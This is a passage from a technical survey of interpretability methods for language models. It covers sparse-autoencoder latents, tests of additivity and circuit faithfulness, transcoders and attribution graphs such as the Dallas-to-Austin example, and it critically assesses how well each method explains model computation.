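The experiments on nullspace latents come closest to testing a mechanism. These latents' directions have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Ablating some of them changed the model's uncertainty far more than ablating random latents did. For the latent with the largest effect, the change shrank when the researchers froze the step that rescales the residual stream before the prediction, which indicates that the latent acts partly through that intermediate step.

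Context-binding latents are hard to label because what they represent seems to change from text to text. In one text, a pair of them seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. An AI judge compared steered text with examples of what each latent had fired on. For the most steerable pairs, it could not decide in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

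Many dense latents also come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents for a variable that can be positive or negative. If the model uses that variable as a unit, each latent is only part of it. Sun and colleagues suggest that dense latents might span the right subspace without lining up with the model's own directions. They were able to explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found.

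### Whether the effects of several latents add up

Testing latents one at a time predicts their joint effect only if their separate effects add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured whether they do. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, removed 384 random subsets of them, and recorded a behaviour such as the model's preference for the correct verb form. They then fitted a formula that adds up one fixed effect per latent. Their measure, the SAE Additivity Residual, is the share of the variation in behaviour that this formula does not explain.

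An additive formula can leave little variation unexplained even when latents interact substantially. Suppose a behaviour scores 0 with two latents removed, 1 with only one present and 3 with both. The interaction accounts for a third of the joint effect, but the best additive formula leaves only about 5% of the variation unexplained.

The study compared the SAE's latents with random rotations, which mix the same 16 contributions into 16 new directions with the same total. Latents had lower residuals than rotations in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median residual was 0.0218 for latents and 0.1196 for rotations. Adding a term for each pair of latents raised the average rank correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of subsets from 0.9782 to 0.9959.

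This is evidence that the SAE's choice of directions matters, but the rotations are a weak comparison. If the rest of the model were linear, the residual would be zero for every choice of directions, so the gap depends partly on how much each intervention changes the model's state. Removing latents only sets some activations to zero, while removing rotated directions can make a latent's activation negative, which the SAE never does. These less natural states may account for some of the difference.

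The effects of steering latents were much less additive. Ma and colleagues combined 16 published steering latents in Llama-3.1 8B and measured the effect on 1,400 exam questions. Summing the individual effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, and the predicted ranking of combinations had a correlation of 0.5874 with the real one. Adding pairwise terms raised the correlation to 0.7790 but still left 39% of the variation unexplained.

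## Circuits built from SAE latents

Latents act together when a model produces an answer, so testing them one at a time can't explain a whole behaviour. An explanation also has to identify which latents the behaviour depends on and how each one affects the next. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for doing this from a model's input to its output. The first version, from 2024, covered Pythia-70M, which has six layers, and a later version added Gemma 2 2B, which has 26.

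### From a pair of sentences to a circuit

The method starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number m that measures the behaviour. In this example, m is log P(are) − log P(is), which equals the difference between the two words' logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities). m is low for the first prompt and high for the second, and the circuit should explain this difference.

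The researchers attach an SAE to the output of every attention layer and every MLP layer, and to the residual stream after each layer. In Pythia they also attach one to the embeddings, the vectors that first encode each token. At each of these sites, the activation vector h becomes

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c + e

where each z is a latent's activation, each d is that latent's direction, c is the decoder's offset and e is the reconstruction error. Including e keeps the model's outputs unchanged. Every latent and every error then counts as a node that a circuit can include. A latent is a single number, but an error node in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers.

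Each node then gets a score for its indirect effect, which is the change in m from patching its value a on the first prompt with its value a′ on the second. Measuring this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every node, so the researchers estimate it. The cheapest estimate, attribution patching, multiplies the change in the node by the slope of m at the starting value. Integrated gradients is slower but more accurate, because it averages the slope at N points between the two values:

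effect ≈ (a′ − a) × (1/N) × Σ ∂m/∂a

The sum adds the slopes at αa + (1 − α)a′ for α = 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, (N − 1)/N. Marks and colleagues use N = 10.

Attribution patching and integrated gradients can give very different estimates when the model responds to a latent only above some threshold. Suppose m = ReLU(a − 1), where a is the latent's activation, and a rises from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2. Attribution patching uses the slope at 0, which is 0, so it estimates no effect. Integrated gradients averages the slope at ten points (3, 2.7, 2.4, ..., 0.3). The slope is 1 at seven of them and 0 at the other three, so the estimate is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. In Pythia, attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream.

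The researchers average the scores over many prompt pairs and keep the nodes whose effect is larger than a chosen threshold. They score connections in a similar way, by multiplying the change in the earlier node, the later node's sensitivity to the earlier one, and the sensitivity of m to the later node. For a connection between the residual stream at one layer and the next, they subtract the part of the effect that passes through the attention and MLP layers in between. If all the prompts share a template, the same latent at two token positions counts as two nodes.

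A node with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, even if the model couldn't do the task without it. The circuit therefore shows how the model handles the difference between the prompts and may omit latents the model needs for both.

### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit, the researchers replace every node outside it with that node's average value at the same token position. Let m(C) be the average of m when only the circuit C is left intact, m(M) the average for the whole model, and m(∅) the average when every node is replaced. Then

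faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps everything else, written M∖C:

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The best scores are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

Suppose the logit difference is 5 for the whole model and 1 with every node replaced. If it is 4 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. If it is 1.4 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1, so little of the behaviour remains without the circuit.

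The two scores need not add up to 1. If the model had a second route to the answer, ablating the circuit might leave a logit difference of 3 and a completeness of 0.5, while faithfulness stayed at 0.75. Faithfulness can also exceed 1 when the ablated nodes outside the circuit had been lowering the logit difference.

Marks and colleagues compute these scores on sentences they did not use to find the circuit. They leave out the first third of each circuit because its latents respond to particular words, and the new sentences contain different words. The scores therefore do not test the earliest steps of each circuit.

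### Matching a verb to its subject

The main benchmark is subject–verb agreement, with four kinds of prompt:

| Structure | Example | Correct next verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are, not is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like, not likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does, not do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have, not has |

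The third is the hardest because the verb has to agree with "athlete", although the plural "managers" is closer. The paired prompt changes only the subject, to "athletes".

Marks and colleagues illustrate Pythia's circuit for this structure with "The girls that the assistants hate". It has 86 nodes, of which 69 are latents and 17 are error nodes, and they fall into three groups:

- **At "girls"**, 48 latents and 8 error nodes register that the subject is plural. The earliest latents respond to particular words, with labels such as "boys", "women" and "athletes". Later ones have broader labels, such as "plural nouns" and "plural subjects".
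- **At "that"**, 5 latents and 4 error nodes register the start of the clause. Their labels include "relative pronouns" and "tokens after plural nouns".
- **At "hate"**, 16 latents and 5 error nodes in the last two layers choose the verb form. Attention brings the subject's number forward from the earlier positions, and latents for the end of a plural noun phrase then make plural verbs more likely.

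The circuit has no nodes at "the" or "assistants". The method detects only differences between the two prompts, and "assistants" is the same in both, so the model may still use the nearer noun.

According to the researchers, latents that detect the subject's grammatical number directly promote matching verbs, and a second route uses latents that detect clause boundaries to help carry the number to the end of the clause. Gemma's circuit also has latents that track the number of a noun phrase and stay active until it ends. In Pythia, the circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases share more than 85% of their latents, so most of them are not tied to one sentence template.

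The circuit is easy to follow, but it may not describe the variables the model uses. Grammatical number has only two values, yet the circuit has 48 latents at the subject alone. If later layers read number as one variable, these latents resemble the giraffe and elephant latents in the drawing model. Each would stand for certain words, and the number variable would be a weighted sum of the latents.

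Marks and colleagues also built circuits automatically for thousands of behaviours, which they found by clustering text according to Pythia's internal activity. One cluster contained numbered lists, such as "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter". In its circuit, some latents copy a particular number, such as 3, from earlier in a repeated pattern, and others turn many different numbers into the next one. Another cluster, in which the next word was "to", involved two separate mechanisms. The researchers left evaluating these circuits as an open problem, so we can't tell from the examples how often the method succeeds.

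### Circuit sizes and the error nodes

Circuits of latents were much smaller than circuits of neurons found with the same method. In the latent circuits, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance on the agreement tasks, and about 500 for most of Gemma's. Explaining half of the performance took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Human raters also found latents easier to interpret, giving those important for agreement across a relative clause in Pythia an average score of 62.3 out of 100, compared with 30.2 for the corresponding neurons.

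However, the circuits the researchers interpreted explain much less. To keep the number of labels manageable, they chose thresholds that gave small circuits, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. Both circuits have a faithfulness of 0.21. In the invented example above, that would raise the logit difference from 1 to 1.84, compared with 5 for the whole model. The account of how number passes from the subject to the verb therefore covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

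Error nodes also make the circuits look smaller than they are. If a dictionary's latents never fired, almost everything in the model's activations would be in the error nodes, of which Pythia has only 19 per token. A circuit of only these nodes would have a faithfulness of 1 but explain nothing. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the attention and MLP error nodes did limited damage, but removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest score that any circuit could reach.

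The completeness test gives better evidence for the latents. Ablating only a few of them eliminated the model's performance, even with every error node left in place. Achieving the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. The latents in the circuit are therefore necessary for the behaviour, although they may need the error nodes to produce it.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, an informal account of partial results, repeats the faithfulness test on Gemma for relative clauses, scoring each prompt separately, and finds that the average can be misleading. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes, selected by attribution patching, had a mean faithfulness of 0.833, but this depended on prompts where the model barely preferred either verb. On such prompts, the denominator of the faithfulness score can be close to zero. If the logit difference is 0.4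 for the whole model, 0.3 with everything ablated and 0.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is (0.8 − 0.3) / (0.4 − 0.3) = 5. Restricting the test to the 16,433 prompts (out of 50,538) on which the model clearly preferred the right verb lowered the mean to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of these and failed almost completely on the rest.

Extreme values affect the original scores less, because Marks and colleagues average m over all prompts before dividing. But this average can still hide the fact that a circuit works on only half of the prompts.

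The same account includes a speculative explanation of the error nodes, which not all of its authors accept. In Gemma, attention brings the subject's number to the last token at layer 16, and an important latent for plural subjects appears at layer 18. Influential error nodes appear in the layers before that latent. The authors suggest that these nodes hold partly computed versions of it, which no SAE on a single layer can detect. If this is right, the latents mark the results of some computations, but the steps that produce those results are in the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves out.

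### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

A circuit is more convincing if it predicts what happens in new situations. Marks and colleagues tested this with a method called SHIFT, in which a person reads the latents in a circuit and ablates those that should be irrelevant to the task.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on Pythia's activations to tell from a short biography whether someone is a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting either profession or gender. Its circuit contained 67 latents. They judged 55 of these irrelevant to profession, including one that fires on female-related words in biographies of women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

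| Pythia-70M classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents removed with the help of balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed with the help of balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
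| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A gender accuracy of 50% means that the classifier's output no longer reveals gender. The labels correctly predicted what would happen when profession and gender no longer coincided, as they always had in the classifier's training data. Removing 55 random latents left worst-group accuracy at 24.4%, so the choice of latents mattered. The neurons in the circuit were so hard to interpret that the researchers gave up selecting them by hand.

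The results for Gemma are weaker. Shi and colleagues report that removing 43 of the 46 latents in its circuit raised worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 50.0%. Retraining raised it to 92.9%, close to the 93.1% of a classifier trained on balanced data. A method without SAEs, which compares each biography with 20 chosen keywords, reached 86.7%. They also point out that the person choosing the latents knew the task, and that the study did not compare SHIFT with a direction trained to detect gender.

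The experiment may show little about the model's intermediate steps. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that removing only the 10 latents at the embeddings gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% worst-group accuracy, almost as good as removing all 55. An embedding depends only on the token itself, so removing these latents is much like deleting "she" and "her" from the text. The paper attributes this problem mainly to the dataset and argues that it extends to the experiments on Gemma.

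SHIFT therefore shows that labelled latents can help someone find and remove an unwanted cue. The method would work even if the latents were only groupings and not units of the model's computation, as long as together they covered the gendered words and left out the evidence about profession.

### Whether circuits recur and are specific to a task

If a circuit describes how a model performs a task, most of it should recur across examples of that task, and it should matter less for other tasks. Michael Li and Nishant Subramani test both properties in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, naming the person who receives something, finding an object's colour in a passage, and an easier and a harder set of science questions.

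For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they take the K% of units with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least P% of these example circuits. The main results use K = 10 and P = 50. The paper has three measures:

- **Reuse** is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If an example has 1,000 units and 170 of them are in the task's circuit, its reuse is 17%.
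- **Necessity** compares ablating the circuit with ablating a random set of the same size. If accuracy is normally 80%, and falls to 72% with the random set and 24% with the circuit, necessity is (72 − 24)/80 = 0.6.
- **The specificity gap** is the fall in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit, minus the average fall from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks.

Across five models, circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers were consistent but not specific, with a median reuse of 88.6% and an average specificity gap of 0.7 percentage points. Circuits of MLP neurons had the opposite pattern, with a median reuse of 3.9% and an average gap of 29.4 points.

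One might expect latents to combine the strengths of both, since SAEs are meant to separate the variables that neurons mix together. Li and Subramani tested this on Gemma 2 2B, with one SAE on the residual stream after each of its 26 layers. They chose SAEs with an L0 as close to 100 as possible. The share of variance these SAEs failed to reconstruct on the task prompts ranged from 6% at the first layer to 53% at layer 22.

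| Gemma 2 2B | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate units | 234 | 239,616 | 425,984 |
| Reuse | 91–100% on every task | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Average specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

The latents behaved much like neurons. Their higher average reuse comes mostly from addition, where reuse was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. Without addition, the averages would be roughly 13% for latents and 10% for neurons. Latent reuse was 22% for naming the recipient, 29% for finding the colour, and between 2% and 5% for the other three tasks. When the researchers required a latent to appear in 75% of examples, reuse was no higher than 8.4% on any task.

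Necessity was also similar for latents and neurons. On addition, colours and the two sets of science questions, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 for latents and from 0.61 to 1.03 for neurons. Ablating a task's own latent circuit removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and between 55% and 72% of its accuracy on the other three tasks. Ablating another task's circuit removed between 26% and 31% on these four tasks, so the latent circuits were only partly specific. The Boolean logic results were uninformative because the model was close to guessing before any ablation.

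The recipient task shows most clearly what the shared latents do. Its circuit had 256 latents, but ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own most important latents instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by between 12 and 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between examples.

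That result has two possible explanations. The model may use different units for different names, or it may use one shared variable, such as which of the two names to ignore, and the SAE may split that variable into latents for particular examples. Shi and colleagues describe evidence of such splitting in GPT-2 small, where an SAE spread a two-valued variable for the position of the names over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. A circuit of such latents can be faithful on every example without revealing the rule the examples share.

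Using SAEs with four times as many latents did not increase reuse on the three tasks where it was highest. Reuse stayed the same for recipients and colours and fell slightly for addition.

The one apparent advantage of the latent circuits was their smaller size. They contained 226 latents on average, compared with 2,242 neurons, and had similar necessity and specificity. But part of this difference comes from how the researchers selected the units. They scored only the latents that changed between the paired prompts, which numbered between 10,700 and 31,100 per example. The top 10% of these is at most 3,110 latents, whereas the top 10% of all neurons is about 24,000, so the latent circuits were bound to start out smaller.

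The circuits found also depend on the attribution method. Li and Subramani repeated the work with a second method, relevance patching, and for latents in Gemma they reached the same overall conclusions about reuse, necessity and specificity. But in the main study, which used attention heads and MLP layers as units, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no shared units) to 1 (identical). The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56 on average. A circuit found by one method is therefore not necessarily the model's only mechanism for a task, or even its main one.

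### What a faithful circuit proves

A faithful circuit shows that a set of nodes is enough to produce a behaviour on a certain kind of prompt, but not that those nodes are the model's units, because any way of dividing up the activations gives a faithful circuit if the circuit includes enough nodes. Even if the latents were random directions, they and the error would add up to the original activation. Faithfulness can therefore be evidence for latents as units only if they reach a high score with fewer nodes than the alternatives, and without relying on error nodes.

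The comparison with neurons in *Sparse Feature Circuits* provides only limited evidence of this because it was biased toward latents. An SAE is trained to keep most of its latents at zero. According to Marks and colleagues' figures for their Pythia SAEs, about 1,860 latents are active on an average token across all 19 sites. The same sites have 9,728 neurons, nearly all of which are nonzero. For this reason alone, a circuit of latents would probably be smaller than a circuit of neurons, even if latents were no closer than neurons to being the model's units. The study also counted every coordinate of the residual stream as a neuron, although the residual stream has no natural axes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) later found that circuits of MLP neurons could be just as small as circuits of latents.

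Neither faithfulness nor completeness tests the connections in a circuit. Both scores depend only on which nodes researchers keep and which they ablate, so they would be the same even if every connection were wrong. Without the connections, a circuit only lists latents and does not describe the model's steps. In the agreement circuit, latents for plural subjects at "girls" are supposed to cause particular changes in the latents at "hate", which then favour a plural verb. Researchers could test this by altering the latents at "girls" and checking whether those at "hate" change by the predicted amounts, using sentences unlike the ones in which they found the circuit.

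## Circuits traced through transcoders that replace the MLP layers

To test a connection between two latents, researchers need to predict its strength. This is hard for SAE latents because an MLP layer usually lies between them. Each MLP layer in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, and a latent can change the input of many of them. Because the neurons are nonlinear, the effect on each one's output depends on its other inputs. For example, if a latent adds 1 to the input of a ReLU neuron, the output rises from 1 to 2 when the other inputs add up to 1, but stays at zero when they add up to −2. The latent's effect on a later latent combines thousands of these effects and varies with the model's input.

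Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use surnames to illustrate a limit of patching. Patching might show that, on one text, a latent for Polish surnames helps activate a latent after the MLP layer. It would not show whether English surnames also activate the later latent, or whether the Polish-surname latent sometimes fires without activating it. Averaging over many texts gives a more general answer but no longer shows what mattered on any one text.

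### From a layer to its transcoder

Their solution is to replace the MLP layer with a transcoder. It has the same encoder and decoder equations as an SAE, but its loss compares its output ŷ with what the layer itself produces:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

Here x is the input to both the layer and the transcoder, and MLP(x) is the layer's true output. Each latent has an encoder direction (a row of the encoder matrix), which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction (a column of the decoder matrix), which it adds to the layer's output.

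Because the layer's output goes straight into the residual stream, a latent in a later transcoder can read it without passing through any neurons. The earlier latent's contribution to the later one is

activation of the earlier latent × (its decoder direction · the later latent's encoder direction)

Suppose a "Dallas" latent has an activation of 3 and the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a "Texas" latent in a later layer has the encoder direction (0.5, 1, −1). The dot product of the two directions is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, so the Dallas latent adds 3 × 1.1 = 3.3 to the Texas latent's input. On another text the Dallas latent's activation will differ, but the 1.1 will stay the same. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted to separate the fixed part from the part that changes with the text, because the fixed part describes the connection on every input.

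The fixed part can also show what a latent responds to without example texts. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder direction of one latent in GPT-2 small's first layer by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish surnames.

Transcoder latents seem to be no harder to interpret than SAE latents. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents. On models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also did at least as well as SAEs at balancing sparsity against accuracy.

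### Cross-layer transcoders

With one transcoder per layer, a circuit can contain many near-copies of the same latent, because models often strengthen the same information over several layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports a path of length seven made up entirely of latents for Copenhagen.

Their alternative, which they developed at Anthropic, is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ therefore adds up contributions from all the layers so far:

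ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where a(1) is the list of latent activations at layer 1, and so on. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty of λ × tanh(c × ‖d‖ × a) for each latent, where ‖d‖ is the length of all its decoder directions joined together and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active latent pays something close to a flat fee.

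To find the connection between two CLT latents, one first adds up the earlier latent's decoder directions for every layer from its own to the one just before the later latent's. Suppose the Dallas latent reads at layer 2 and the Texas latent at layer 5. The Dallas latent's decoder directions are (0.6, 0.8, 0) for layer 2, (0.2, 0, 0.1) for layer 3 and (0, 0.3, −0.2) for layer 4, which sum to (0.8, 1.1, −0.1). The dot product of this sum with the Texas encoder is 0.4 + 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.6. If the Dallas latent has an activation of 3, its contribution to the Texas latent is 3 × 1.6 = 4.8.

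In the Copenhagen example, the CLT reduced the chain to latents at layer 1. The resulting circuit is easier to read but may omit steps that the model takes.

The fixed part of a connection was less informative than Dunefsky and colleagues had hoped. With millions of latents sharing one residual stream, many pairs have a large dot product by accident. Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of 1,000 latents on about 150 million tokens. Even among the strongest positive connections, a significant proportion joined latents that never fired together, so the model probably never uses those connections. Weighting connections by how often both latents are active removes many of these, but it also promotes some connections that are almost zero. Ameisen and colleagues therefore mostly studied one prompt at a time, except in narrow domains such as addition.

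### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Putting a CLT in place of every MLP layer gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. Its errors build up, because each layer receives inputs that earlier errors have already distorted. To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for a single prompt. They run the original model and make two changes based on what they record:

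- **Error terms.** At every layer and token position, they add the difference between the MLP's true output and the CLT's prediction.
- **Frozen values.** They hold attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their recorded values. They do the same for the factors that rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it.

The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original. The error terms guarantee this match however poor the latents are, as the error nodes do in Marks and colleagues' circuits, so the match is not evidence that the latents are right. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere. To learn whether the two models work in the same way, researchers have to change something in both and compare the results.

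The frozen values leave only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers between one latent and the next, even when attention carries the information to another position. A latent's input is therefore an exact sum. The Texas latent might receive 4.8 from the Dallas latent, 1.0 from other latents, 0.4 from the token embeddings and 0.8 from error terms, for a total of 7.0. The latent fires if the total is above its threshold.

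An attribution graph shows these sums for a whole prompt. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active latents, the error terms and the most likely output tokens, and each connection is weighted by how much one node contributes to another. Error nodes have no incoming connections, so a path traced back to one ends there without an explanation.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. To prune it, the researchers take the absolute value of each connection and rescale the connections into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled connections, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. Suppose the output receives 3 from latent X and −1 from latent Y, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. X gets half of its input from a token embedding and half from an error node, while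 Y gets all of its input from the embedding. The embedding's influence is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625, and the error node's is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

By default, pruning keeps enough nodes to cover about 80% of the influence, then enough of the remaining connections to cover 98%. This usually leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the connections.

The same calculation gives two scores for how much of a graph the latents explain. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at token embeddings rather than error nodes, which is 0.625 in the example. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by each node's influence. In the example, the shares are 1 for the output, 0.5 for X and 1 for Y, and the weights are 1, 0.75 and 0.25, so the score is (1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1) / 2 = 0.81.

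Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for a graph of the 18-layer research model on which they developed the method:

| One example prompt | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One transcoder per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The replacement scores differ far more than the completeness scores because errors accumulate along a path. If 80% of each node's input comes from sources other than errors, only 0.8³, or 51%, remains after three steps. CLT graphs have shorter paths, so they lose less.

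### Grouping latents and checking the graph

A pruned graph may still contain hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group latents by hand into "supernodes". For example, the model completes one of their prompts, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". Three latents fire on "Digital", each for different capitalisation or in different contexts. The researchers treat them as one because only the initial D matters here and all three connect to the same later latents.

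Latents often have to be grouped because a single one is too specific to describe a step. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No latent was active on all twelve, although many seemed to represent "say 'during'". If the model has a single variable for choosing that word, the cross-layer transcoder has divided it among many latents.

The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers check it by intervening in the original model. They change a group of latents, calculate the new MLP outputs for a range of layers, and hold those outputs fixed while the later layers run as usual. They often set latents to the negative of their original activation or lower, since setting them to zero may change the output too little. They usually choose the range of layers that has the largest effect.

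Some of these checks are almost certain to succeed. Suppose that in the graph, A activates B, which activates C. Inhibiting A subtracts A's decoder direction from the residual stream, and the researchers measure B with B's encoder direction. The graph's connection from A to B is the product of those same two directions, so B will nearly always fall by the expected amount. The effect on C is more informative, because it depends on whether the original model passes the change on as the graph predicts.

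### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known graph comes from a companion paper by the same team, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which uses a CLT with 30 million latents trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answers "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

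The graph suggests that the model uses both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" activate latents that promote naming a capital. The Texas latents and the capital-naming latents then activate latents that promote saying "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the latents before they measured the effects of interventions:

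| Group inhibited | Effect on other groups | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas and "say Austin" fall, "say a capital" barely changes | Other state capitals |
| Capital | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" fall, Texas barely changes | |
| Say a capital | | Words that are not capitals |

They then tested the middle step directly. They identified a group of latents for California from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they inhibited the Texas group on the Dallas prompt and activated the California group instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still named Dallas, so this answer could not have come from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Some swaps to places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention, which may mean those latents fit the circuit less well.

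This is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step and uses it to find the capital, but weaker evidence that the latents are the units of that step. The Texas swap would also succeed if the model stored each state as a combination of other variables. In the drawing model described earlier, swapping the giraffe latent for the elephant latent gave the right picture even though the model computed with height and ear size. The group also includes a latent for law and government in Texas, whose legal meaning has little to do with this question. The meaning that the latents in the group share seems closer to a unit here than any single latent does.

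### How often the predictions hold

Dallas was a success that the researchers chose to present. They also measured how well the method works more generally:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Full replacement model, without error terms, gives the same most likely token as the original | 50% of prompts |
| Rank correlation between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it in the original | 0.72 over 20 prompts |
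| Similarity between the original's and the local model's response to the same change, one layer later | Cosine of about 0.8, normalised squared error of about 0.4 |
| Graph gives satisfying insight, in the researchers' own judgement | About a quarter of the prompts they tried |

The largest CLT on the 18-layer model got the 50% figure on a fairly hard test. The test used only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes easy words that almost any approximation would get right. A single mistake at any layer can also change the answer. Even so, the latents alone failed to reproduce the model's choice half of the time.

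The correlation of 0.72 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes some direct effects that the method of intervention makes almost certain. Comparing the models' responses is a more demanding test, since it checks how each model's whole state changes. A cosine of 0.8 means that even with ideal rescaling, the local model's response would miss 36% (1 − 0.8²) of the original's squared response. That is the gap one layer after the change, and it grows considerably over later layers, which explanations with several steps depend on. Larger dictionaries did not help, and showed signs of being slightly less accurate.

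These response tests used the 18-layer model, where the CLT's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The error was 21.7% on Haiku, the model used in the Dallas case. The researchers suggest that the interventions in their case studies worked better than expected from these errors partly because the interventions changed several latents at once and the researchers mostly looked for effects in the right direction.

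The graphs can fail completely on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Graphs also leave out inactive latents by default. In Haiku, latents for familiar names suppress latents for being unable to answer a question. Explaining why Haiku answers confidently requires knowing why these "can't answer" latents are off, but they don't appear in the graph.

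### What frozen attention leaves out

With attention patterns frozen, a graph can show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", and Haiku predicts "Sally" next. The graph shows latents for the earlier "Sally" promoting the same word, but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. The pair of attention heads described earlier, which continue a repeated phrase, already explains this behaviour in small models, so the newer method explains less on this prompt.

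The gap is more serious on a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to latents on the tokens after "(B)" in the question, which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three latents that seem to fire on correct options. Interventions showed that these latents were important, but the researchers could only guess how attention used them.

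The standard intervention tests also hold attention patterns fixed, so they cannot fill this gap. If a latent acts mainly by changing attention patterns, neither the graph nor the tests will show this effect. This may be why "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest tracing attention through pairs of latents. An attention head compares a vector from the position that is looking for information with a vector from each position it might look at, and the resulting score helps determine the attention pattern. If both vectors are sums of latents, and M is the head's combined weight matrix, the score contains a term for every pair:

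activation of i × activation of j × (direction of i · M × direction of j)

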